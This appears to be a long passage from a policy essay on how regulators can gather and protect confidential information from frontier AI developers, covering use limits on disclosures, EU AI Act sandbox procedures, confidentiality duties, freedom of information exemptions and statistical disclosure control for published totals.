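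A leak could hurt a developer far more than a fine would. Mulani and Whittlestone think a small government unit with strict security would be unlikely to cause one, but they offer no evidence for this. They also suggest borrowing experts from outside organisations, which would mean more people who had read the reports later working elsewhere. A regulator that held several developers' plans would also be a more attractive target for spies than any single developer. Asking developers for less information is a stronger answer to the worry about leaks. Officials can plan using the approximate size of a training run and the level of danger a test revealed, and a developer can report both without explaining its methods.

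Competitors could still benefit from knowing only the bare facts. A company that learned of a rival's launch date could bring its own launch forward. Until about a month before launch, a range of dates would be almost as useful to officials as an exact one. Anonymous summaries offer less protection than they do in other industries because there are few frontier developers. If a minister warned that one company expected a major advance in cyber capabilities by autumn, its competitors could probably guess which one.

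Some test results are dangerous no matter who holds them. The Ada Lovelace Institute argues that a democratically representative government has the legitimacy to decide which information is hazardous. That is a good reason not to leave the decision to companies, but it doesn't show that officials can keep a toxin recipe safe. For most policy purposes, the test score and a description of what the model did would be enough. The European Commission's code requires more, including at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, which let the AI Office check a company's interpretation of its own results. Samples from biological weapons tests may include text that nobody should circulate, so it would be safer for officials to inspect them on the developer's premises.

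Developers may also worry that officials will hold them to their forecasts. The code states that the AI Office will treat information about future plans as subject to change.

### How reporting duties can discourage testing

The fear of penalties is a harder problem because it can affect what a developer learns about its own model as well as what it reports. Suppose a company suspects that a new model could help someone make a nerve agent. A thorough test would take weeks, and a reassuring result would gain the company little. The company would have to report an alarming result to the regulator, and that result might later be used in court as proof that it knew of the danger. The company could avoid this by not running the test, because it would then have nothing to report.

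Mulani and Whittlestone recognised the problem and suggested that the government give developers assurances about how it would use the information, and perhaps some protection from liability. Ritchie's British opinion article *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* describes a similar difficulty at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models but cannot compel companies to cooperate. If the institute tells a company about a danger the company had not noticed, the company could become liable for negligence.

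Both American laws leave room for this behaviour. They require a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, so a company that assesses less has less to send. Both also require large developers to publish a framework for assessing these risks and to follow it, which makes it harder to stop testing altogether. But the developer writes the framework and can choose vague commitments or easy tests. A regulator can limit this by setting a minimum programme of tests. The EU code partly does this by requiring tests throughout development and a full risk assessment before release.

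A use limit deals with the incentive directly by letting officials use an alarming result to warn hospitals or plan a new rule, but not as evidence against the company that reported it. Current rules offer little protection of this kind. Under the EU code, an incident report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but this does not stop the AI Office from using the facts in it. In New York, the office that receives the summaries on internal use must consider passing them to the Attorney General, who can sue for penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. California's law is a little more protective, because its list of documents that officials may pass to other authorities includes incident reports but not these summaries.

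Ritchie would keep the testers and the regulator in separate bodies, with strict limits on what they share. He argues that there is precedent for this, since companies already trust the AI Security Institute not to pass their secrets to the competition and communications regulators. But those regulators do not decide whether a frontier model is safe. A frontier AI regulator would have far more use for the institute's findings, and so more reason to press for them.

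Use limits also have a drawback. A company that had broken the law could report the breach to stop the authority from using the evidence. A narrower limit would protect the report itself but let the authority prove the breach from other documents. This would be harder to abuse but less reassuring to a cautious developer. Neither version stops injured people from suing. If a legislature removed that right as well, victims would lose the chance of compensation so that the government could get early warning.

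### An invented example of a developer's choice

The following example is invented, and shows how a use limit could change a developer's decision. Joining a disclosure scheme is worth €5 million to the developer, perhaps because it would learn sooner how the rules apply to its next product. By joining, it accepts an additional 1% chance of a leak that would cost €400 million and an additional 5% chance of a €30 million penalty. If it cares only about the average outcome, it will join when:

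benefit > (chance of leak × cost of leak) + (chance of penalty × size of penalty)

The expected cost is €4 million for a leak and €1.5 million for a penalty, a total of €5.5 million, so the developer stays out. If a use limit cuts the chance of a penalty to 1%, the total falls to €4.3 million and the developer joins. The developer would join at any chance of a penalty below about 3.3%.

Better security could do even more, because leaks account for most of the cost. If the authority halved the chance of a leak, the total would fall to €3.5 million and the developer would join without any use limit. But a small change in the risk can reverse the decision. With the use limit in place, increasing the chance of a leak from 1% to 1.2% would raise the cost to €5.1 million and keep the developer out. Nobody can estimate the risk that precisely, so a real company would probably decide based on how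 much it trusted the officials involved.

The example is most misleading if readers take its developer as typical. Suppose a second company has the same figures, except that it knows it has broken a safety rule and expects a 40% chance of a penalty if it joins. Its expected cost is €16 million. A use limit that cuts its chance of a penalty by the same proportion, to 8%, lowers the expected cost to €6.4 million, which is still too high for it to join. The regulator then hears only from the company with less to hide. If it treats that company's results as typical of the industry, it will underestimate the danger.

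The use limit makes a refusal more informative. Both companies would stay out if there were no limit, and the regulator could not tell them apart. Only the second still refuses once the limit is in place, which gives officials a reason to look at it more closely. In practice they could draw only a weak conclusion, because an innocent company might also refuse if it had an unusual amount to lose from a leak.

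The calculation also treats joining as a yes-or-no decision, but a company can join and tell the regulator very little. And it counts only the downsides for the developer, so a scheme that suits every participant may still be too risky for the public if a leaked document could help someone build a weapon.

### Voluntary or compulsory disclosure

The EU code provides some evidence of who volunteers. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed it, and xAI has signed only the safety chapter, according to the Wikipedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. That chapter contains the forecasts and the unredacted reports, so confidentiality did not stop these companies from agreeing to it. But a company that doesn't sign still has to satisfy the AI Act in some other way, so the list of signatories is poor evidence of who would join a scheme with no law behind it.

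A purely voluntary scheme may well weaken over time. Ritchie argues that companies may become less willing to share their models as the models grow more dangerous, so the scheme would fail when governments needed it most. According to a California State Assembly analysis of an earlier bill, a group of current and former OpenAI employees complained in a 2024 open letter that AI companies had only "weak obligations" to share what they knew about the risks.

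Mulani and Whittlestone warn that mandatory or duplicated requests may reduce the amount and quality of what companies share. They cite no evidence, but this is plausible because companies tend to answer formal demands narrowly. The warning applies most to matters of judgement, such as an odd test result that the company's own researchers do not yet understand, and much less to simple facts, where officials need only a brief answer.

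A legal duty therefore works better for a short list of facts: the start and approximate size of a large training run, the expected release date, and whether staff are making heavy use of an unreleased model. Officials can partly check the training run details against other records, for instance if they also require cloud computing companies to report on large customers, as the Ada Lovelace Institute suggested. A duty that applied to every frontier developer would also stop a company from gaining an advantage by keeping quiet. Unexplained results and tentative concerns are better suited to a voluntary channel that limits how the regulator can use the information.

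The institute would have asked for information first and legislated only if companies withheld it. But officials can learn so little from silence that it would be safer to legislate for the short list from the start. They would then at least know which models to ask about.

Even a compulsory notice would not cover every model. The EU's duties apply only when a company offers its model in the European market, so they probably would not cover a model that stays inside an American laboratory. Companies can also omit things from their reports, and sometimes only their staff will know. SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from retaliating against employees who work on safety risks and report a serious danger to the Attorney General or a federal authority. Under this protection, such an employee could tell the Attorney General about an alarming test that the company had left out of its quarterly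 summary.

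## Admitting a developer, agreeing the test plan and closing the test

Officials who want to examine a product, rather than read reports about it, need a procedure for admitting its developer and ending the test. The EU has the most fully documented procedure. The AI Act outlines it, and the European Commission adopted the detailed rules on 10 November 2026 as Implementing Regulation 2026/2487. These rules apply to every sandbox under the Act, including any that the AI Office opens. Europalov's *KI-forordningen* (2026), a page from a Norwegian tracker of EU law, reproduces the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation* (2025), a draft from December 2025, sets out the steps article by article, though the final wording may differ.

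### Applying and being selected

Under the draft, a system was eligible if it was not yet on the market or if its developer planned to modify it substantially. *ΕΕ*, a summary of the final rules on the Greek business site Newmoney, describes the same condition. A developer can apply together with a customer, such as a hospital that will use the product. Because the Act admits systems rather than models alone, a frontier developer would have to apply with something like an unreleased assistant or coding agent.

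The draft listed five criteria for choosing among eligible applicants: how much the project needs a sandbox, how much regulators would learn from it, its value to the public, its maturity and economic viability, and how innovative it is. A frontier developer would score well on learning and innovation. New safety measures count as innovative under the final recitals, so the developer could apply with a new safeguard against misuse. It would score lower on need, because one need listed in the recitals is a lack of testing facilities, and frontier developers have their own. Small firms that meet the criteria also have priority.

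An authority that wants a frontier developer to take part can, to a limited extent, use the selection criteria to help it. According to the recitals on Europalov, authorities can add criteria that are reasonable and justified. One could be the value of early warning about new capabilities. The authority would have to announce this criterion before inviting applications, since the selection has to be transparent.

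*Article 58* of the European Union's AI Act, which covers how sandboxes operate, gives authorities three months to answer an application. Rejected applicants can appeal. Small firms normally take part for free, while larger ones may have to cover the authority's actual costs. Newmoney reports that a company with no office in the EU must also appoint a representative there who takes responsibility for its compliance.

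Fees would hardly deter a company that can afford to train a frontier model, but delay might. The draft allowed up to two months for the exit report, so the decision and the report alone could take five months. By then the developer may have launched the product or replaced the model inside it.

A developer also has to disclose some information when it applies, before it and the authority have agreed which details are secret. The Act already requires authorities to keep information from their sandbox work confidential, but a cautious developer could still begin with only the type of system and the legal question it wants to examine, and leave the launch date and test scores for the test plan. If the application is too vague, however, the authority may discover only after admitting the developer that none of its staff can assess the product.

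### What goes into the sandbox plan

After selection, the developer and the authority agree a sandbox plan. The European Commission's draft required the plan to identify the system, the aims and scope of the work, an end date and the legal requirements being examined. The plan also had to state whether the test would use personal data, in which case a data protection authority may need to take part. If the risks justified it, the plan had to include safeguards and a procedure for reporting serious incidents. Both sides had to consent to any later changes.

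A developer is protected from administrative fines only if it follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith. For a large company, the maximum fine for breaking the rules on high-risk systems is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, the same as for general-purpose models. The protection also covers other laws, such as data protection law, if the authority responsible for them actively helped to supervise the system and gave guidance on compliance. A developer worried about a data protection fine therefore has a reason to involve that authority, even though more officials will then see its product.

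Participants remain liable for harm to other people. If an AI medical assistant under test recommends a dangerous dose and a patient takes it, the patient can still sue, even though the authority agreed to the test plan. A frontier developer testing a product with many users should therefore check that its insurance covers such claims.

Some mistakes in a test plan cause trouble only months later. If an official tells the company in a meeting that a warning label is enough, nobody writes it down, and another official later disagrees, the company will struggle to prove that it followed guidance. An overly precise plan is also risky. If it allows 500 test users and an engineer admits 600, the company has broken its terms and may lose its protection even if nobody was harmed.

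The product description is another weak point in a frontier developer's test plan. The developer may replace the model behind an assistant several times during a six-month test without renaming the assistant, and the exit report would then describe a product that no longer exists. The plan should identify the exact model version and list the changes that require a new test, such as further training or access to new tools.

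A developer could also easily overlook the draft's rule on secrecy. Under the draft, companies were to identify, as best they could, any confidential information in the plan, and authorities were presumed free to disclose anything the plan did not mark. But a developer writes the plan before it knows what the tests will find. Suppose a coding agent unexpectedly finds a way to escape a widely used type of virtual machine, the software that keeps programs apart on a shared computer. If the plan marks only the agent's design as confidential, the authority would be presumed free to disclose this result, and the developer could correct the plan only with the authority's agreement. It would be safer to mark whole categories at the start, such as all results on cyber capabilities.

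Special terms of this kind may be harder to obtain under the final rules. The draft asked authorities only to take account of templates from the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which brings together representatives of the member states. According to the recitals on Europalov, authorities should depart from those templates only where strictly necessary and justified. This helps start-ups, which get the same short form everywhere. An authority testing a frontier developer's product would need non-standard terms on secrecy and access to results, and should prepare its reasons for them before the developer applies.

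### Turning legal requirements into tests

The draft required the plan to list the legal requirements being examined, but most are too general to test directly. For example, the AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy without giving a figure. Article 9 requires companies to test high-risk systems against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that are defined beforehand and suit the system's intended purpose. The developer and the authority therefore have to turn each requirement into something measurable, choose a test, and decide what result is good enough.

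In an invented example, a company wants to test a tool that shortlists job applicants, and the legal requirement is to find and reduce bias that could lead to discrimination. The two sides decide to compare the tool's shortlisting rates for equally qualified men and women. They agree that the women's rate should be at least 90% of the men's, and test the tool on 1,000 applications from each group. It shortlists 200 men and 170 women, so the ratio is 85% and the tool fails.

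If the two sides had not set the threshold beforehand, the company could have argued afterwards that 85% was close enough. The sample is also too small. Even if the tool treated both groups equally, a gap at least this large would appear by chance in about one test in twelve. With ten times as many applications and the same rates, chance would no longer be a plausible explanation. The plan should set the sample size as well as the threshold. Otherwise the two sides may discover that the sample is too small only when they write the exit report, with no time left to repeat the test.

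Buscemi and colleagues have proposed software called the Sandbox Configurator, which lets users choose tests suited to their field from a shared library and assemble them into a testing environment. The library could save each authority from devising its own bias test and make results from different countries easier to compare. It cannot supply the threshold for passing that test, however, because how much unequal treatment is acceptable is a legal and political question.

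The method starts from a product's intended purpose, which makes it harder to apply to a frontier developer's product. A shortlisting tool has an intended purpose, but a general assistant can do tasks as different as drafting a contract and looking for software flaws. The capabilities that most concern a horizon scanner may also match no requirement in the plan, and a test library contains only tests that somebody has already thought of. A plan for a frontier product should therefore reserve some time for open-ended exploration and require the developer to report unexpected capabilities, whether or not a legal requirement covers them.

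### Supervised testing in Spain

Spain ran the EU's first AI sandbox as a pilot for the Act. It attracted 44 applications, including some from small firms, start-ups and a French company, according to Infobae's *El Gobierno concluye con éxito el primer 'sandbox' de inteligencia artificial* (2026). The government's final report covers eleven high-risk systems, according to a news agency article, Infobae's *Once empresas someten sistemas de IA de alto riesgo* (2026). They came from fields including medical devices, biometrics, employment, machinery and critical infrastructure. Participants included Airbus, four start-ups and a Galician research foundation.

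The work lasted more than a year and had three phases. Participants first received training and advice on their legal obligations, then analysed and adapted their systems, and finally checked them against the Act. Independent experts advised them throughout. The pilot cost about €4.3 million, or roughly €390,000 per system, although some of the money paid for guidance for other companies. The resulting technical guides, dated December 2025, give companies a practical reference for high-risk systems until official standards are ready.

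The final report concludes that companies found it harder to turn the law into internal procedures and effective controls than to understand it. The demanding areas included risk management, data governance, human oversight and monitoring after release. According to Infobae, the effort depended more on the system's complexity and maturity than on the organisation's size. Eleven systems is a small sample, but if the pattern holds, a frontier developer's lawyers and testers would save it less time than one might expect, because its products are unusually complex.

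No frontier AI developer took part in the pilot, so the pilot provides little evidence about how to attract one. The closest was Google Cloud, one of several large companies that gave technical support to some projects. The pilot also could not show whether protection from fines persuades companies to join, because the Act's obligations for high-risk systems did not yet apply while it ran.

Spain's next sandboxes may involve more authorities. According to Infobae, a bill that the government approved in May 2026 would require each sandbox to include the policy authorities for the sectors it covers and the relevant fundamental rights authorities. For a system that reads medical scans, this might add a health ministry and one or two other bodies. A general assistant could fall within the remit of a dozen ministries, and each would add people who could leak the developer's secrets. The authority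 running the sandbox can keep the group small by limiting the test to one or two uses, such as medical advice, but it will learn less about the underlying model.

### Testing with real users and stopping a test

Some problems appear only when people use a product in real life. Doctors may trust an assistant too readily, or customers may ask it questions its designers never imagined. Article 58 of the European Union's AI Act lets an authority authorise testing in real-world conditions, but the authority and the company must agree on safeguards for health, safety and fundamental rights. In the draft, the plan for these tests was part of the sandbox plan. Developers of high-risk systems can also run such tests outside a sandbox under Article 60, which has applied since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including real-world testing and conformity assessment provisions*.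 A company that only wants a trial with customers may therefore not need a sandbox.

A frontier developer could use this kind of trial to see whether people rely too much on an assistant's medical advice. It would be a poor way to find out whether the underlying model could help someone make a weapon, because the trial would give outsiders access to any such ability. The developer should first test for dangerous capabilities in a closed setting, and the plan should make the trial conditional on the results.

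If a serious risk appears, the authority first looks for a way to reduce it. The European Commission's draft allowed the authority to suspend the test, temporarily or permanently, if no mitigation was possible. The grounds for suspension could be that the participant had broken the plan's conditions, that the authority had found significant risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, or that the participant had given reasons for wanting to stop. According to Newmoney's summary, the final rules oblige authorities to suspend a project that poses serious and irreparable risks. They must also promptly tell the AI Office and explain their reasons.

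When a product exists mainly in the test, as a faulty braking system might, suspending the trial largely ends the danger. A frontier developer whose trial is suspended still has the model and may go on using it internally. A test plan for a frontier product should therefore cover the model as well as the trial, for example by requiring the developer to tighten security around the weights or restrict internal use while the developer and the authority assess the risk.

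A developer could also limit what officials learn by using its right to ask for a suspension. If an early test gave an alarming result, the developer could cite commercial reasons and leave before the more thorough tests began. The AI Office would hear that the project had ended, but it might learn nothing about the result from the stated reasons. The plan can prevent this by requiring the developer to hand over any completed results before it leaves.

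The draft's rule on extensions could cause a similar problem by accident. The two sides would have to agree on any extension at least 30 days before the planned end date. A worrying result in the final month would come too late for an extension, so a plan for a frontier product should schedule the most revealing tests early.

### Written proof and the exit report

When the test ends, the authority produces a written proof and an exit report. The written proof is the company's evidence that it took part. Under the draft, it recorded the activities the company had successfully carried out, the legal requirements examined, and whether the project was complete. The exit report, which is for regulatory learning, repeated this information and added the main regulatory issues and how the participants resolved them, any serious incidents, and lessons for similar cases.

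Different readers have different rights to this material. Article 57 of the AI Act, as reproduced in the European Union's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*, sets the main rules, and the December 2025 draft added others.

| Reader | What they may see |
|---|---|
| The developer | The written proof and the exit report, which was due within two months under the draft |
| The Commission and the AI Board | The exit report, if the developer agrees |
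| Market surveillance authorities, which check products on sale | The written proof and the exit report, and further information about the system on request under the draft |
| Notified bodies, which certify some products | The written proof and the exit report |
| The public | The full exit report, if the developer and the authority both explicitly agree; under the draft, also any non-confidential findings that the authority chose to publish |

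Under the draft, a developer could block publication of the full report but not of a summary of its non-confidential findings. Whether a finding was confidential depended partly on what had been marked confidential in the test plan months earlier. This limit matters little to most companies, but a frontier developer's competitors could learn what to look for from one published sentence about an unexpected jump in a product's cyber skills.

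The regulator could lose a secret in a similar way. The draft told authorities to publish testing tools and benchmarks developed in a sandbox if they had proven useful for complying with the Act and did not infringe intellectual property rights. This makes sense for a test of hiring bias, which other companies can use too, but publishing a held-out test would ruin it. The intellectual property exception may not help if the authority owns the test, so the plan should mark it as confidential from the start.

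The draft did not clearly require the authority to record newly discovered capabilities in either document, though these are what a horizon scanner most wants to know about. For example, the authority might not have to record that a coding agent under test could attack industrial control systems, if the agent harmed nobody and raised no legal question from the plan. A sandbox for frontier products could add a confidential annex on new capabilities, with its own short list of readers. The developer would have to accept the annex when it agreed the plan, because it would have little reason to do so after an embarrassing result.

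The developer does not receive a certificate of conformity, which formally confirms that a product meets the Act's requirements. According to the recitals on Europalov, leaving a sandbox neither approves the product for sale nor creates a presumption that it complies. But market surveillance authorities and notified bodies should take both documents "positively" into account and speed up their assessment to a reasonable extent. The Act also requires other member states to recognise participation and give it the same legal effect, so a company with a choice of national sandboxes has some reason to pick the least demanding one.

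A developer may also answer to different officials after the test than during it. A draft law in the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia would separate supervision inside the state's planned AI sandbox from later market surveillance, and would also divide data protection supervision. The legal scholar Jonas Botta warns that this could lead to disputes over responsibility and create more legal uncertainty than innovation (Botta (2026), in *Gerangel im Sandkasten*). If the sandbox officials accepted a company's method for human oversight and the market surveillance authority later rejected it, the company might escape a fine because it had followed the guidance in good faith, but it would still have to redesign a finished product.

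A frontier developer might nevertheless welcome the separation, because the officials who heard its frank account of a bad test would not be building a case against it. The European Commission's draft weakened that advantage by requiring sandbox authorities to give market surveillance authorities further information when asked. The developer could then face two authorities that disagree about the law but share what they know about its product. It would be better to consult the market surveillance authority on the legal questions while the plan is still a draft, and to restrict its access to the test results. The developer would then learn of any disagreement while it could still change the design.

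## Controlling who sees and uses what the developer discloses

A "confidential" label in a sandbox plan protects a developer only if the law binds the people who read the plan. A reader who keeps the information secret may still use it, for example to open a penalty case. European law has fairly detailed rules on keeping such information secret but far fewer on how readers may use it.

### The duty of confidentiality in the AI Act

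Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission, national authorities, the notified bodies that certify products, and anyone else involved in applying the Act to protect trade secrets, source code and other intellectual property, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 78 Confidentiality*. The duty therefore extends to an outside expert who helps the AI Office test a model. Authorities may request only data that is "strictly necessary" for assessing risk and using their powers. They must store it securely and delete it once they no longer need it for its original purpose.

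Source code has extra protection. Under another part of the Act, available on Mishcon de Reya's site, a national authority can see a high-risk system's code only if it needs the code to judge compliance and other tests and checks have failed to settle the matter.

Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that Article 78 favours companies because authorities can disclose information only where "strictly necessary", while a company can block access simply by claiming a trade secret. In the Act, however, "strictly necessary" limits what authorities may ask for, not what they may disclose afterwards. The objection to trade secret claims is stronger, because Article 78 does not require a company to explain why something is a trade secret, and a busy authority may accept the claim without checking it. A sandbox plan could require a one-line reason for each claim.

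For a developer, the main weakness is that the duty in Article 78 applies "in accordance with Union or national law", so its force depends partly on the country. The article sets no penalty for a leak, whereas in the United States the federal Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for an official to disclose a company's secrets without legal authority.

The rules on passing information along could also be stricter. Article 78 requires an authority to consult the authority that supplied confidential information before disclosing it, but only in certain cases involving police, border or asylum systems. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers the security of connected products, requires the originating authority's prior agreement, according to the law firm Hannes Snellman. A similar rule for sandboxes would let the officials who made a promise to a developer keep control of the information.

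The duty to delete may also lead to little deletion. Horizon scanners compare this year's test results with last year's, so they could argue that they still need almost everything they have collected. They could not argue this if the plan set a deletion date.

### Open-ended secrecy in Spain

Spain's 2023 decree on its pilot sandbox protected the confidentiality of companies' internal procedures, commercial plans, intellectual property and trade secrets, along with the data they supplied for their self-assessments (BOE, 2023). It set no end date for this confidentiality. Outside advisers had to keep what they learned confidential at all times and sign an agreement to that effect, according to the Secretaría de Estado de Digitalización e Inteligencia Artificial, the government department that ran the pilot.

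The decree could last at most 36 months, so it expired by November 2026. Officials probably still have to keep the secrets, because trade secret law and the ordinary duties of public employees continue to apply. But a developer should have more certainty than that, and a plan can provide it by stating that the duty of confidentiality continues after the scheme ends.

Setting a separate confidentiality period for each type of information would be better than keeping everything secret forever. A training method may stay valuable for years, but a launch date is worthless to competitors after the launch. If everything stays secret forever, historians and auditors can never check whether officials understood the warnings they received.

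The Spanish decree also allowed many people to learn what happened in the tests. The authority could share reports on results with other public bodies and invite other regulators as observers. It planned monthly meetings for all participants, which ministries and the European Commission could also join. Such meetings help small firms learn from each other, but a frontier developer could hardly discuss an unreleased model in front of a competitor. The authority could use only fully anonymised information in its public guides, and it needed a company's consent before using its practices as an example.

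### Freedom of information requests

Journalists and competitors can ask a public authority for its documents, but most freedom of information laws have exemptions for business secrets. The EU's institutions must refuse access to a document if releasing it would harm a company's commercial interests, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. The UK has a similar exemption for commercial interests and another for information given to an authority in confidence. In the United States, the Supreme Court held in 2019 that commercial information is exempt at least when its owner keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. A developer dealing with an American agency should therefore get that promise in writing.

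These exemptions have gaps. Britain's exemption for information given in confidence covers only what an authority obtained from someone else, so it may not cover an official's own analysis of a worrying test. The authority could instead rely on the exemption for commercial interests, but it would then have to weigh the harm to the company against the public interest in disclosure. Someone asking whether a model can break into hospital systems would have a strong case for disclosure. A court or an information commissioner may also overrule the authority, so no official can promise a developer that a request will fail.

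A legislature can remove this uncertainty by exempting particular documents from public records requests. California's SB 53 does this for incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use. Such exemptions make it much harder for the public to find out whether officials acted on what they read. An authority could reduce this problem by publishing how many reports it received and how many led to a warning or a further test.

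### Limits on using the information

Article 78 does not stop an authority from using a developer's disclosure to enforce the AI Act, and neither does the limit on the AI Office's compulsory powers.

EU competition law limits the use of information more clearly. The Commission may use information from its competition investigations only for the purpose for which it was acquired. The Court of Justice interpreted an earlier version of this rule in a 1992 case about Spanish banks. It held that national authorities could not rely on what the banks had told the Commission as evidence in their own cases, but could take it into account when deciding whether to open an investigation.

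The same gap would matter a great deal in a sandbox. Suppose a developer reports that its model helped a tester plan a cyberattack, and a use limit prevents the authority from citing the report. An investigator who has read it could still order the same test under the authority's compulsory powers and cite the new result. To prevent this, the limit would have to cover leads as well as evidence. American criminal law has a workable model. When prosecutors compel a witness to testify in return for immunity, they must later prove that their evidence against that witness came from an independent source. Putting the burden of proof on the authority is important because a developer could rarely prove what prompted an investigation.

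Ritchie's idea of keeping the testers and the regulator apart has a precedent in aviation. American pilots can send confidential reports of unsafe events to NASA, which removes names before the aviation regulator sees them. The regulator has agreed not to use the reports in enforcement, with exceptions for accidents and crimes. Removing names would achieve little with so few frontier developers, so an AI scheme would have to rely on keeping the testers and the regulator separate.

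Spain's AI bill, by contrast, would allow further sandboxes only if a market surveillance authority, or an authority that oversees product certifiers, created them for the sector it supervises (Ministerio para la Transformación Digital, 2026). The staff would know their industry well, but in many cases the organisation that receives a company's confidential information would also police its products. A written limit on how that information may be used would therefore be more valuable in Spain than in a country that separates the two jobs.

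### Staff who move between regulator and industry

A use limit binds the authority, but its staff can leave and take what they know with them. Former EU officials must still keep confidential information secret. For two years after leaving, they must also tell their old institution about any new job, and the institution can forbid the job or attach conditions if it relates to their recent work and creates a conflict of interest. American law permanently bars former federal officials from representing others before the government on specific matters they handled, but they can generally still advise a new employer behind the scenes.

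Such rules mainly stop people from exploiting their contacts and do little to stop them from using what they remember. A former official who knows that a competitor spent months on a failed training method can steer a new employer away from it without revealing any document. The competitor would probably never find out, let alone prove it in court.

Long bans on working in the industry would protect secrets but make it harder to hire good testers, who can earn far more at the developers. A few months of paid leave between jobs would deter fewer of them and still last long enough for many launch plans to go out of date. An authority can also limit what its staff learn, since someone measuring whether a model can design a toxin does not need to know how the developer trained it.

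The problem also arises when someone joins from a developer, because they should not immediately read the files of its competitors. Spain's unpaid advisers could hold jobs in business while they served, and the decree barred them only from taking part in the sandbox as providers or users. An authority overseeing frontier models would need to exclude anyone working for a competitor or for an investor in one.

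### When secrecy has to yield

A regulator should not promise absolute secrecy, because it could not keep that promise. Article 78 leaves authorities free to exchange information and issue warnings, and it does not affect anyone's duty to provide information under criminal law.

Serious danger is the clearest reason to share what a developer disclosed in confidence. When a company reports a serious incident with a high-risk system, the market surveillance authority must take appropriate measures within seven days, according to Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER IX*. If the incident involves a breach of fundamental rights law, the authority must also inform the public bodies that protect those rights. In Spain's pilot, the sandbox authority had to forward serious incident reports to sector regulators where a specific law applied, and those regulators could take any action they thought appropriate.

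An alarming result from a closed test is usually not an incident, because nobody has been hurt and no law has been broken. Officials may therefore hesitate to issue a warning, especially if the developer objects. The plan should specify in advance what kind of result justifies a warning, who decides, and how quickly. The developer could have a day to correct factual errors in the warning, but no veto over it. In most cases, officials can tell a hospital, for example, which systems to protect without explaining how the model found the weakness.

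Authorities share information with each other more routinely. A national authority that is investigating a high-risk system but cannot get information about the underlying model can ask the AI Office for help. The original version of *Article 75, EU AI Act* required the AI Office to supply relevant information within 30 days. Bodies that protect fundamental rights can also obtain documents, and *Article 77, EU AI Act* applies the Article 78 confidentiality duty to them. The Commission and member states may also share confidential information with regulators outside the EU that have signed a suitable confidentiality agreement. Each recipient is legally bound to keep the information confidential, but a security failure at any one of them could still expose it.

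Courts can require disclosure too. The EU's new product liability rules cover software and apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. They let a judge order a company to hand over relevant evidence if an injured person has a plausible claim, though the judge must take steps to protect trade secrets. A regulator's promise does not protect the company from such an order, because the order is addressed to the company.

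Whistleblowers also have some protection. Article 78 refers to an exception in EU trade secret law for people who reveal a secret to expose wrongdoing in the public interest. *EU AI Office opens anonymous reporting channel for AI Act breaches* (2026) describes an AI Office tool that lets people with a professional connection to a model developer report harmful practices anonymously, in any EU language. In May 2026, protection against retaliation was still being phased in.

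European whistleblower law is poorly suited to cases where a model is dangerous but its developer has broken no rule. California's protection for employees who report a serious danger is more useful in such cases. An official may also believe that the regulator is ignoring a danger. The EU's general whistleblower law covers public employees who report breaches of EU law, but they are usually expected to use official channels before going to the press. A sandbox should therefore name someone outside the authority whom its staff can go to, such as an ombudsman with security clearance.

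### Why the number of readers matters

Each of these exceptions adds readers, and the risk grows faster than officials may expect. In an invented example, each reader independently has a 0.5% chance of leaking a document. The chance that one reader keeps the secret is 99.5%, and the chance that all of them do is 99.5% multiplied by itself once for every additional reader. With *n* readers:

chance of a leak = 1 − 0.995ⁿ

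The result is about 5% with 10 readers, 22% with 50 and 63% with 200. For 200 readers to be as safe as 10, each would have to be 20 times as reliable. Background checks and training are unlikely to achieve that, so removing unnecessary names from the list is usually a better use of effort.

Real leaks are not independent. A hacker who breaks into a shared server can take every file at once, however careful the readers are. Investigators also have a good chance of identifying a leaker in a group of 10, which may make its members more careful than those of a larger group. A short list could therefore reduce the risk of leaks by more than the formula predicts.

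A very short list is also dangerous, because three officials without a virologist may misread a biology test, and a small group can bury a result that embarrasses a minister. The authority can safely include more people by limiting what each person sees. Most of the 200 officials preparing for a new model need to know only the likely month and the type of risk. Perhaps ten need the test results, and even they rarely need the developer's methods.

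### What a published total can reveal

An authority that publishes a total or an average to inform the public about the industry may still expose individual companies if there are only a few. Suppose five developers tell a regulator that they will spend 60, 30, 5, 3 and 2 billion euros on training next year, and the regulator publishes only the total of 100 billion. Publishing the average of 20 billion would disclose just as much, because everyone knows there are five companies and can multiply to get the total.

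The second-largest developer subtracts its own 30 from the total and learns that the other four will spend 70 between them. If it assumes the largest will spend all 70, its estimate of the largest developer's spending is only 17% too high. A member of the public, who has no figure to subtract, learns much less.

Statistical offices have dealt with this problem for decades, because many industries have one or two dominant firms. Some use the p% rule, under which they withhold a total if one contributor could estimate another's figure to within a chosen percentage, *p*. They check what the second-largest contributor could learn about the largest, since it can subtract more than any other competitor. Its estimate is too high by the sum of all the smaller contributions, so the office publishes the total only if:

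total − largest − second largest ≥ (p ÷ 100) × largest

In the example, the margin on the left is 10. If *p* is 20, the required margin is 12 (20% of 60), so the regulator withholds the total. With *p* at 15, the required margin would be 9 and the regulator could publish the total. Choosing *p* means judging how close a guess must be to do harm.

The rule assumes that the second developer knows nothing about the three small ones. If it can estimate from their published accounts that they will spend about 10 altogether, it can work out the largest developer's figure almost exactly. Repeated publication can also reveal a developer's figure. Suppose the largest developer joins the scheme a year late and the others' figures stay the same. The regulator first publishes an average of 10 for four companies, then an average of 20 for five. Both averages would pass the rule with *p* at 15. But the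 totals are 40 and 100, so anyone can work out that the newcomer reported exactly 60. Officials therefore have to check each new figure against everything they have already published.

### Delay, ranges and warnings in words

When a total fails the test, the regulator can publish it later, since a competitor gains little from learning what the largest developer spent two years ago. Delayed publication works well for public accountability and for research on how the industry has grown. However, it comes too late to serve as a warning, and waiting does not make a dangerous test result safe to publish.

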